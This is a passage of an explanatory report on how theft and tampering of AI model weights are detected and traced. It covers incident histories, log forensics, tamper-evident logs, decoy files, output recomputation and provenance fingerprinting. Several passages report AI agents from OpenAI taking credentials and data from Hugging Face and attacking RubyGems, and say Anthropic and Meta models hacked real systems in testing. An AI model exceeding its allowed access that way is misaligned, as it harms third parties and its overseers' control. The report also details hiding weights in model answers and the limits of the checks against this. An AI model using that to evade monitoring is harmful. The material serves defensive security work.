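An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a research team's training runs in June and July 2024 by tampering with code. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. It publicly confirmed the episode on 19 October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial models and that the rumours greatly exaggerated the damage.

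The ByteDance case is the clearest public allegation that someone deliberately interfered with training at a large AI company. It is a poor guide to how well subtle tampering can be detected, because the alleged aim was to make a team's experiments fail, which researchers are likely to notice. Someone planting a backdoor would want the training run to look successful. ByteDance has not published a technical account of which records exposed the interference or how the company ruled out effects on other models.

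### Break-ins through forums, clusters and suppliers

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Executives told staff that April, and *The New York Times* made the breach public on 4 July 2024. OpenAI had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. According to the newspaper's sources, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

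The security firm Oligo gave the name ShadowRay to a series of attacks on computer clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Attackers had been getting into clusters exposed to the internet since at least September 2023, and Oligo reported the attacks nearly seven months later, on 26 March 2024. Ray's makers had disputed that the weakness the attackers used was a flaw, because they intended the program to run only inside a protected network. As a result, many security scanners did not flag it.

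Many of the intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which creates a noticeable load. The same access could have let them copy or alter models and training data. Oligo found that these were exposed, but did not show that anyone had changed a model. The owner of an affected cluster would therefore have had to check every model trained there since the first sign of entry.

Attackers also used a supplier to get into Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for leading AI developers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM, a free package that lets programs use many AI models through one interface, that had been altered to steal credentials. A programmer noticed the same day because the package made a computer run out of memory, and the altered versions were withdrawn within hours. Mercor confirmed a week later that it was among the companies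 affected.

The package was available only briefly, but withdrawing it did not revoke the credentials it had already stolen. Because of Mercor's place in the supply chain, a breach there could expose the data and methods of several developers at once. Meta suspended its work with Mercor while it investigated.

Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, discovered a breach on 6 October 2026. A second breach began on 23 October at an outside provider that hosted some of its research machines, and the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines the next day. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they obtained billing information, datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data. Fireworks published an updated notice on 9 November.

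That was a fast disclosure compared with the others here, but it is unclear how quickly Fireworks noticed the first breach, because the public account gives no date for the original entry. The software company Notion, a Fireworks customer, learned of the incident on 2 November and heard four days later that intruders might have accessed its customers' data.

| Case | Entry or first act | Discovery | Public disclosure |
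|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's theft from Google | 21 May 2022 | Late December 2023 | March 2024 |
| OpenAI forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 |
| ShadowRay | September 2023 or earlier | By March 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| ByteDance training runs | June 2024 | By August 2024 | 19 October 2024 |
| LiteLLM and Mercor | 24 March 2026 | 24 March for the package; Mercor's own date not public | 31 March 2026 for Mercor |
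| OpenAI's agents | 20 April 2026, first file; 11 July, entry to Hugging Face | Late May, first signs; 13 July, Hugging Face cuts access; 20 July, OpenAI makes the link | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Fireworks, first breach | Not public | 6 October 2026 | October 2026, updated 9 November |

### Why the public record may be incomplete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed thefts of a leading developer's weights as of December 2025, and the 2026 cases above add none. OpenAI's agents took code, credentials and datasets from Hugging Face. The "AI-related data" stolen from Fireworks could include models, but the company has not said so. Weights have also leaked from people who received them legitimately. In January 2024, for example, Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models, which carried a watermark.

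Companies can often choose whether to publish a breach, especially if it involves no personal data. OpenAI kept quiet about the forum break-in for over a year, and ByteDance spoke up only once rumours were circulating. Ding's theft became public through a criminal case, which requires a suspect prosecutors can identify and charge. A developer that finds an unexplained transfer from its weights storage, but can't prove what left or who took it, has less to report and a stronger reason to stay silent. Reporting laws may require developers to disclose some of these cases.

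A company willing to disclose every incident may still not know about some of them. OpenAI has acknowledged some of its agents' activities only after outsiders reported them. According to two people cited by Claims Journal, OpenAI employees learned that their AI had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Publicity about the breach may have prompted them to search their records or disclose what they already knew.

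Outsiders could uncover more of OpenAI's incident because the agents left accounts, files and messages on public websites, a trail that a quiet theft of weights would not leave.

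## Can logs show months later that model weights were copied?

Logs can show months later that an account opened a weights file, or that a terabyte left the network, if the developer recorded those events and kept the records. Logs alone seldom prove that the terabyte contained the model's weights. The intruder's logs helped Hugging Face, but after a quiet theft, investigators may have only the developer's own records.

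### What each kind of record can prove

Identity systems record logins, new access tokens and permission changes. Storage systems can record which account read which file. Network equipment records flows, meaning which addresses exchanged data, when, and how many bytes. Cluster schedulers, the programs that assign work to a developer's machines, record who started each job and where it ran.

Investigators learn most by combining login, storage and network records. Suppose an engineer's account logs in at 2 a.m. from an unfamiliar address and starts a job that reads the entire weights file. The machine running the job then sends roughly the file's size in data to an outside address. Each event alone could have an ordinary explanation. The read might be a routine evaluation, and the transfer might be a dataset or a backup. Together, the events make a strong case that the weights were copied.

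Legitimate copying makes theft harder to detect. For its largest model alone, the K2-Horizon team would have sent about 1,800 checkpoints to outside cloud storage during pretraining. A stolen copy sent to the same cloud company might look routine, because flow records usually show the company's address but not which customer's account received the data.

Login records identify an account, but someone other than its owner may be using it. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intruders who signed in with employees' real credentials and downloaded source code through the ordinary web interface. In at least two cases the intruders also copied whole virtual servers, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. They never switched the copies on, so the security software on them never ran. In a sample log from the paper, the copying starts at 03:37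 and the intruder deletes the copy at 04:05. If someone took weights this way, the original server's file log might contain no trace of it, and investigators would need the log of the system that manages the virtual servers.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity events | Which account logged in, from where, and what access it gained | Whether the owner or a thief was using the account |
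| Storage reads | Which account read the weights, when, and how much of the file | Where the data went next; reads from a backup or a copied server |
| Network flows | How many bytes passed between two addresses, and when | What the bytes contained |
| Cluster jobs | Who started a job and which machines ran it | What the job's code did beyond its stated purpose |
| Virtual server and backup logs | That someone copied or restored a whole server | Which files they took from the copy |

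### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. The largest K2-Horizon model, at 758 gigabytes, would take 1.7 hours. Such a burst stands out on a machine that rarely sends anything out, but the copying could finish before anyone reacts.

A patient thief could copy 1% of a one-terabyte model each month. That is 10 gigabytes a month, or less than 4 kilobytes per second, which is easy to miss in ordinary traffic. But copying the whole model would take more than eight years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that after a leak lasting months or years, the stolen model may no longer be worth having. A thief who wants a current model therefore has to copy it faster and accept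 a higher risk of detection.

| Time taken to copy 1 terabyte | Average rate |
|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 125 megabytes per second |
| 30 days | 386 kilobytes per second |
| 122 days, the median length of an espionage intrusion | 95 kilobytes per second |
| 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM | 29 kilobytes per second |
| 100 months, at 1% a month | 3.9 kilobytes per second |

Whether these rates stand out depends on the machine. If a service sends users 1 terabyte of answers a day, a theft spread over 122 days adds 8.2 gigabytes a day, or 0.8%, which is probably less than the difference between a weekday and a Sunday. The same daily amount would be easy to notice on a storage server that has no reason to contact outside addresses. Monthly totals for each machine and destination can also reveal a transfer too slow to notice from its rate, since 10 gigabytes sent to one unfamiliar address is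 odd at any speed.

Developers can also limit the speed of outgoing data, and Rinberg and colleagues say Anthropic does this. Limiting the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second would lengthen a theft from 2.2 hours to 93 days.

### When the theft is older than the logs

Extra time helps only if the logs last as long as the intrusion. Yoder and colleagues report that in many of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, the evidence of how the intruders first got in was gone by the time anyone looked. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs.

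A company that keeps 90 days of logs and discovers an intruder on day 393, the BRICKSTORM average, has no logs from the first 303 days. If the intruder copied the weights in one burst at a random moment, there is a 23% chance that the logs still cover it. If a terabyte of weights leaked at a steady rate over the whole 393 days, the logs cover the last 229 gigabytes, so investigators could establish that there was a leak but not how much had leaked before the logs began.

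Keeping logs longer does not help with machines that send none. The BRICKSTORM intruders favoured network appliances and virtual server hosts, which companies often leave out of their inventories and central logging. These appliances have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software, so Kutscher advises companies to forward their logs to a central, long-term store.

Other evidence sometimes survives longer than the main logs. In several cases, the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM and investigators found it only in old backups. Windows servers also keep a separate record of user access that often goes back much further than their ordinary event logs. A recent lack of suspicious activity is weak evidence that the intruders have left. In one case, after the victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a version of BRICKSTORM that was set not to contact them until a specific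 date months later.

The theft of a Microsoft signing key is the best-documented case of an investigation that lacked the logs it needed. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used the key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break encryption. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, because it did not have the relevant logs.

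In the meantime, Microsoft had published an explanation, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The company wrote that a system crash in April 2021 had left the key in a snapshot of the computer's memory. Staff had then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the group could have reached it through an engineer's account. By November 2023, Microsoft had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that this was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, when it acknowledged that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. Microsoft had no logs that could disprove the explanation, and for six months the post presented a plausible guess as a finding.

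The intruders left better evidence when they read email, at least for one victim. The US State Department had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which compared the programs opening its mailboxes with the usual pattern. The alert had raised false alarms before, but when it went off in June 2023, staff investigated and told Microsoft. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft later turned on the log for them but could not provide past entries, because it had never collected them.

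The dates of the intrusion were also uncertain. The Commerce Department was first told that 21 June was the date the group accessed its data, but later records moved the date back to 6 June. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start of the whole campaign, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because that date was based on logs kept for only 30 days.

Microsoft could trace the use of the key much better than its theft. Its identity system no longer signed anything with the key, so any token that carried the key's signature was a forgery. The group also had to present those tokens to Microsoft's servers, which recorded them. A thief who runs stolen weights in private sends nothing to the developer's servers, so the developer can't detect the theft this way.

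### How to make a log that nobody can quietly rewrite

An intruder with access to the logs may delete the entry that records the theft. Tamper-evident logs make such a change detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which the software computes each new hash from the latest entry and the previous hash. A change to entry 3 alters its hash and every later one, so anyone who kept a copy of the final hash can recompute the chain and see the mismatch. This can be slow, because checking one early entry in a chain of a million can mean computing nearly a million hashes.

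A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, needs far fewer. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, the root. Suppose a storage log has eight entries, and entry 6 records that an account read the weights file:

```
                      R8
              /                \
          h1234                h5678
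         /     \              /     \
       h12     h34          h56     h78
      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of entry 6, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together, and R8 is the root of the whole log. An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 6, it consists of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. An auditor who has the entry and a trusted copy of R8 then does the following:

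1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with R8.

If the results match, the log contains entry 6 exactly as the auditor received it, and the auditor didn't need the other seven entries to check. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that the number of hashes in the proof grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

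A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the root, R6, when the log had six entries. R6 was the hash of h1234 and h56. Now the log has eight entries, and its operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor checks that h1234 and h56 hash to R6, and that all three, combined as in the diagram, hash to R8.

Now suppose an intruder rewrote entry 6 after the auditor saved R6, then recalculated every hash above it. The original h56 still gives R6 but not the new root, while the altered h56 gives the new root but not R6, so the intruder can't pass both checks without breaking the hash function.

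This check depends on the auditor having kept a copy of the old root. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* warns that without separately kept roots, someone could change a record and recalculate the whole tree undetected. A dishonest operator could also show different people different versions of the log, but would have to maintain each version indefinitely, and people shown different versions would discover this if they compared roots. Cosigners are one remedy. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, defines a cosigner as a service that signs views of a log to vouch for its correct operation. Public logs of model signatures can use the same kind of tree.

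Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, promise protection only for events logged before an intruder took over the system. After that, the intruder can omit events or invent them. A Merkle tree also can't supply an entry that nobody recorded. If the Commerce Department had kept all its logs in one, the tree would still have contained no mailbox records from before Microsoft turned on that logging. A developer that keeps old roots and hashes but deletes the entries after 90 days could confirm that a rediscovered entry was genuine, but couldn't recover a lost one from its hash.

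If a tamper-evident log shows no unexplained reads of the weights, it is stronger evidence against theft than an ordinary log would be. When the log still matches a root that an auditor saved earlier, nobody has removed a record of such a read since the auditor saved that root. A thief could still have copied the weights by a route that the log did not cover.

### Decoy models that raise an alarm

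A canary can reveal a theft that the logs missed. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy model file that triggers an alert when someone loads it. The owner only has to leave the decoy in private storage. The file uses Pickle, an older model format that can contain program code as well as numbers. When a computer loads the decoy, the code looks up a unique internet name, and the service that manages the name alerts the owner.

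The alert does not depend on how long the developer keeps its logs, so a thief who took the decoy in January and loaded it in December would still set off the alert. Because each decoy has its own name, the alert also identifies where the decoy was stored. NVIDIA expects few false alarms from well-placed decoys but reports no trial of how often thieves load them.

Several kinds of thief could avoid detection. Someone who knows which file is the real model, as an insider probably would, can leave the decoy alone. A careful spy might well examine stolen files on a computer with no internet connection, which cannot send the signal. A thief could also inspect the file for code before loading it. NVIDIA itself recommends safer formats such as safetensors, which stores a model's numbers without code that runs on loading. If a company has moved all its models to safetensors, a lone Pickle file might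 look suspicious.

A developer could instead place a decoy in any format and set an alert for anyone who reads it from storage. That would catch a thief who copied everything in a folder, even if they never loaded the file, but it again relies on the storage logs. With either kind of decoy, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nobody stole the real weights.

### Recomputing a model's answers

A developer that sells access to a model cannot block all outgoing data, because the model's answers have to reach users. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls the servers that run the model and hides pieces of the weights in those answers. They propose recomputing a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted machine to find tokens that the model would not have produced.

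To produce each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one using pseudorandom numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the draw. If computers always did the arithmetic identically, only one token would be correct at each step, and nobody could hide data in the choice of tokens. In practice, rounding differences occasionally change which token is drawn. Rinberg and colleagues found that this happened for about 2% of tokens in their experiments.

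The check therefore allows for some variation. For each token in an answer, the trusted machine estimates the probability that an honest computation with slight rounding differences would have produced it, and flags the token if that probability falls below a threshold.

This limits how much information an intruder can send without being flagged. If *k* different tokens would pass at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Without a check, a free choice from a typical vocabulary can carry about 16 bits. If 2% of positions allowed two tokens and the rest allowed one, the limit would average 0.02 bits per token, or 1/800 of the unchecked amount. The measured limit is higher than in this simplified case because the threshold has to be loose enough to let honest answers through.

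Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the ceiling to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. More generally, they claim a factor of at least 100. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model through ordinary traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

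That is a large improvement, but intrusions can last that long, and an average BRICKSTORM intruder would have had time to finish. At the more cautious factor of 100, the theft would take 100 days, which is less time than the median espionage intrusion lasts. The ceiling also rises with traffic, so a service that sends ten times as much text gives the intruder ten times the capacity.

The false alarm rate is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as less than 10⁻², or 1%, in their abstract but as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in their list of contributions. If honest answers were 500 tokens long, a 1% rate would produce about five flagged tokens per answer, and a 0.01% rate would produce about one flagged token in every 20 answers. The lower rate would be much easier for security staff to work with, but they would still have to combine flags across many answers before suspecting anyone.

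The experiments used only honest text. The researchers calculated an upper limit on how much an intruder could have hidden in it, without staging a theft. They did not have to guess a particular hiding method, but the limit depends on the prompts, and they acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that leave more room than ordinary conversations do. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models by having a smaller one draft the text.

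Checking a random sample of messages can be enough. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. Recomputing an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted machine already has the full answer and can check all its tokens in one pass.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the rest of the system. The developer must log every prompt, answer and seed in a tamper-evident record. The intruder must not control the checking machine, predict which messages it will select, or influence the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent about this last condition. Their main threat model lets outside users choose seeds, but their appendix warns that the protection weakens sharply if an attacker can choose them. The method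 does not cover weights that leave through a developer's laptop, a backup or the timing of messages.

The researchers designed the check for a running service, but a developer could also apply it to old traffic. They suggest using a version of the code from before the intruder arrived as the trusted reference. At 1 terabyte of text a day, keeping everything for 393 days would take 393 terabytes, while keeping a random 1% would take about 4 terabytes. The developer would have to choose that sample secretly as the answers went out, keep the old model and software working, and have permission to store users' conversations for that long.

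## If a copied model turns up elsewhere, can its owner prove where it came from?

If someone publishes a copied model's weights, the owner can usually prove the connection, because models trained separately almost never end up with closely matching weights. If the copy runs behind a website or a programming interface, the owner can test only its answers. These tests have improved quickly, but they still miss some copies and sometimes flag unrelated models.

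### Planted marks and natural fingerprints

The oldest approach is to write a mark into the weights. In 2017, Yusuke Uchida and colleagues trained image-recognition networks so that a secret calculation on some of the weights produced a chosen string of bits. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to read such a mark. A year later, Yossi Adi and colleagues removed this requirement with a mark that is in effect a backdoor planted by the owner. They trained networks to give preset labels to a few unusual pictures. If the owner sends those pictures to a suspect service and gets the preset labels back, that is evidence of copying.

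Owners of language models can plant questions and answers in the same way. Either kind of watermark has to be in the model before the thief takes it, but an owner who planned nothing can still use natural fingerprints. (Marks in the text a model writes are a different tool, for showing that someone trained another model on it.)

| Method | What the owner needs | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
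| Mark written into the weights | A mark added before the theft, and the secret for reading it | Weights |
| Planted questions and answers | Extra training before the theft, and the secret list | Answers |
| Natural similarity of weights | The original model | Weights |
| Natural similarity of behaviour | The original model; for one test, the order of its training data | Answers, or the probabilities behind them |

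### Do the weights line up?

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next step. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping unit 17 with unit 900, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in another. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same order.

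Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in the first is to each unit in the second.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the greatest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely that pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on.
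4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an agreement at least this close if the models had started from independent random weights.

If two models are independent, every pairing of their units is equally likely. With only ten units, a pairing in perfect order would occur by chance about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The owner sets the false alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. At a threshold of one in a billion, an unrelated model has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrongly flagged as related, whatever data it was trained on.

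The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2. The test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

A thief who reordered the units would defeat this version. The researchers therefore made a second version that first matches the two models' units by how they respond to inputs. It gives no exact guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like genuine p-values. Its scores for related pairs were almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

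Crude damage doesn't hide a model's origin either. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compare the numbers two models use to represent the same tokens. They added random noise as large as the numbers themselves to this part of a Llama model. Its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, about the same as guessing, but the signal of its origin stayed above 99% of its maximum. Their method also classified every pair of models correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such tests.

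Some white-box tests examine a model's internal activity as it runs. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) identifies models by how they refuse harmful requests. The method averages a model's internal activity over harmful prompts and subtracts the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction called a refusal vector. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and those of unrelated models averaged less than 0.01. The method assigned all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. The gap between related and unrelated models was also wide enough to reject models unrelated to any of the families, which is harder than choosing among six known ones.

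A match in the weights shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Both developers may also have started from the same public model, which is common and often legal. An owner who built on someone else's public model has to show that the suspect model shares the owner's later changes. Dated hashes of the owner's checkpoints, in a log that nobody can quietly rewrite, would help establish who had the weights first.

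### What a model's answers give away

Black-box tests have generally performed far worse than white-box ones, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out. One reason is that a service may add its own instructions, look up documents or choose words at random, any of which changes the answers without changing the model.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by asking multiple-choice questions. It uses distinctive mistakes as evidence, because good models share correct answers. From 3,000 exam questions, it selects 40 for which the owner's model picks the same wrong option whatever order the options appear in. The model must also strongly prefer that option, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The owner then asks the suspect model each question with the four options in four different orders, 160 queries in all, and counts how often the suspect model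 makes the same mistake.

In one example, the original model was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A fine-tuned descendant agreed with it on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and a separately trained Qwen model agreed on 10. On 40 questions chosen at random, the descendant agreed on 32 and the separately trained model on 21, which would be much weaker evidence of descent.

The researchers tested Stemma on 56 public models with up to 14 billion weights, comparing 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated pairs. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, Stemma detected 86 of the related pairs (87.8%), while the best of four earlier methods detected 19.4%. That comparison somewhat overstates Stemma's advantage, because many of the original models received plain text while the suspects received chat-style prompts, which made the other methods less accurate. When every model received plain text, Stemma detected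 89.8% and the best earlier method detected 81.6%.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TOPF that uses longer answers. The owner sends the suspect model about 20 ordinary prompts, such as mathematics problems. The owner then runs each reply through their own model and three unrelated reference models, recording the probability each model assigns to every token. A small neural network, trained beforehand on replies from the owner's model and the reference models, condenses these probabilities into a fingerprint. If the fingerprint is closer to that of the owner's model than to those of the reference models, the suspect is probably a copy.

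At a 3% false alarm rate, TOPF's detection rate depended heavily on which model the owner was protecting:

| Original model | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.2% |

An owner would therefore need to measure the rate for their own model before relying on a clean result. The rate also depends on the number of queries. For Qwen3-8B, the method detected 68.5% of copies with three queries and 88.9% with 20.

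Similar behaviour can also mislead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Their test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. An owner who shuffled the data and recorded the order can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage and check whether later passages score higher. An independent model's scores would be unrelated to that random order, even if its developer used the same texts.

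The researchers tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower. The test also helps show who copied whom, because only a model that descends from the owner's training run should carry traces of that run's training order.

The test works best when the suspect service reveals token probabilities. Otherwise the owner has to estimate them from the service's answers. If the owner has only text generated by the suspect model, a few hundred tokens can be enough, but the owner must first repeat the last part of the training run several times with the data in different orders. Without that retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

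### How many matches are enough?

Suppose an owner has planted replies to 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the planted reply to each. If the prompts are independent, the probability of at least five matches is

Σ (from *k* = 5 to 20) C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20−*k*) ≈ 0.0000014,

or about 1.4 in a million. C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of 20.

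Five matches are strong evidence if the owner already suspects a particular service, for example because a former employee founded it. They are much weaker evidence if the owner found the model by searching. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to Cisco, and a search through two million unrelated models would produce about 2.7 false matches.

| Matches required out of 20 | Chance for one unrelated model | Expected false matches among two million |
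|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 730,000 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1 in 29 million | 0.07 |
| 7 | 1 in 1.4 billion | 0.001 |
| 8 | 1 in 88 billion | 0.00002 |

Requiring eight matches removes the problem if the 1% figure is right. If the true chance is 5%, eight matches would again produce about 5.7 false matches among two million models. The matches may also not be independent. Many developers train on the same web pages, so an unrelated model that matches one reply may be more likely to match another. The owner should measure the chance rate on many unrelated models instead of assuming it.

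The owner also has to choose the prompts, the expected replies and the threshold before testing the suspect model. Otherwise, the owner could try thousands of prompts and present only the 20 that matched, which could make unrelated models look related. A hash of these choices in a public log would prove that the owner made them before the test. Each test reveals its prompts to whoever runs the suspect service, so a careful owner would keep some in reserve.

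With its 1% false alarm rate, Stemma would flag about 20,000 unrelated models in a search of two million, so it is suitable for testing a suspected copy but not for finding one. A p-value of one in 100 million, as in most of the training-order tests, would give only 0.02 expected false matches in the same search.

Small test sets can't establish such low rates. Cisco tested its free Model Provenance Kit, which compares models' weights and settings, on 111 pairs of models. The kit got four wrong, all involving extreme changes to a model's structure or vocabulary. It raised no false alarms on the 56 unrelated pairs, but a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still have about a 6% chance of raising none.

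An investigator may also have one suspect model and many possible sources. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test whether the candidate closest to the suspect is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they set it aside as a probable source and repeat the test on the rest. Using 455 models, they ran trials with 50 candidates, two of which were true ancestors. The method found both ancestors in 96% of trials and named 2.1 candidates on average.

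### What survives fine-tuning, merging and compression

Planted replies can disappear after ordinary training. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested two established methods, IF-SFT and Chain&Hash, which teach a model fixed replies to unusual prompts. Both worked at least 90% of the time in newly marked models. After light fine-tuning, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models produced none of the replies planted by either method. In a Qwen model, between 12.5% and 87.5% of the IF-SFT replies survived, depending on the fine-tuning data.

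KinGuard teaches the model more than 300 short texts about invented families, then checks whether the model continues them more accurately than other texts. After the same fine-tuning, its scores ranged from 62% to 100%. The score measures how well the test separates the two kinds of text, so guessing would give 50%. An unmarked Llama 2 model scored 55%, so 62% is only weak evidence that a model was marked.

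*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model forget its answers to 100 chosen questions. In a Mistral model, the share of questions that still showed the mark fell from 100% to 87% after 1,000 steps of further training, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. The mark survived merging better. When the researchers mixed the marked model equally with another, every question still showed the mark, while Chain&Hash's replies had vanished. When the marked model made up only a fifth of the mixture, 11% of the questions showed the mark with one merging technique and 100% with another.

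Natural fingerprints usually last longer than planted ones, because ordinary fine-tuning changes only a little of what a model learned in pretraining. In a comparison by Xu and Sheng across 48 derived models, three white-box methods identified the source every time, while two planted methods averaged 52% and 58%. Refusal vectors still scored 0.97 or more after quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision. Merged models scored between 0.67 and 0.79. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, lowered scores further, and a pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against its relatives. TOPF also worked well after quantisation and less well after fine-tuning and merging.

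Most of these tests used changes that any developer might make for ordinary reasons. A determined adversary can weaken many marks and fingerprints, especially after learning which method the owner uses. Neither Stemma nor TOPF tested its method against deliberate evasion. Both say that a match should support other evidence, such as licences and development records, and should not be treated as proof of copying on its own.

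### A different mark in every copy

Most of these methods can show that a model was copied, but not which copy leaked. A forensic watermark can identify the leaked copy if the owner gives each copy its own mark. The copies behave almost identically, but a small part of each one's weights encodes something like a serial number.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested such a mark as a defence against thieves who compress a model before copying it out. They compressed a small Qwen model about 16-fold, and after further training it lost only 1.6 points on a multiple-choice exam. That much compression would make copying a model from a server about 16 times faster.

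The watermark stores 128 bits that record when and where the owner made the copy. An error-correcting code adds extra bits, and the method spreads the encoded message across randomly chosen weights in one layer. The changes are small compared with the normal variation in those weights. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor, once the model was loaded. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits had flipped, and the code recovered the whole message.

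Brown and colleagues consider this the most promising of the three defences they studied because it requires few resources and is reasonably robust. But they marked only one layer and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Their fine-tuning was also much lighter than a thief might use. They trained their own compressed Qwen model on a billion tokens to restore it, about 800 times as many as they used in the fine-tuning.

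If such a mark survived, it could help investigators when old logs have gaps. Suppose a developer keeps copies at three data centres, two partners and a backup site, and replaces each copy with a newly marked one every month. If a stolen model appears two years later with the mark of the backup site's March copy, the thief must have taken it after the developer created that copy. If the developer also deleted the copy in April, the theft happened between those dates. Investigators could then search one site's records for one month instead of every site's for two years, although the mark would not identify the thief.

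Individual marks also give every copy a different hash, so the developer needs a separate approved hash for each one. The developer must protect the list that links marks to copies from intruders, because anyone who could edit it could shift the blame to another site.

### Four models with a disputed or hidden origin

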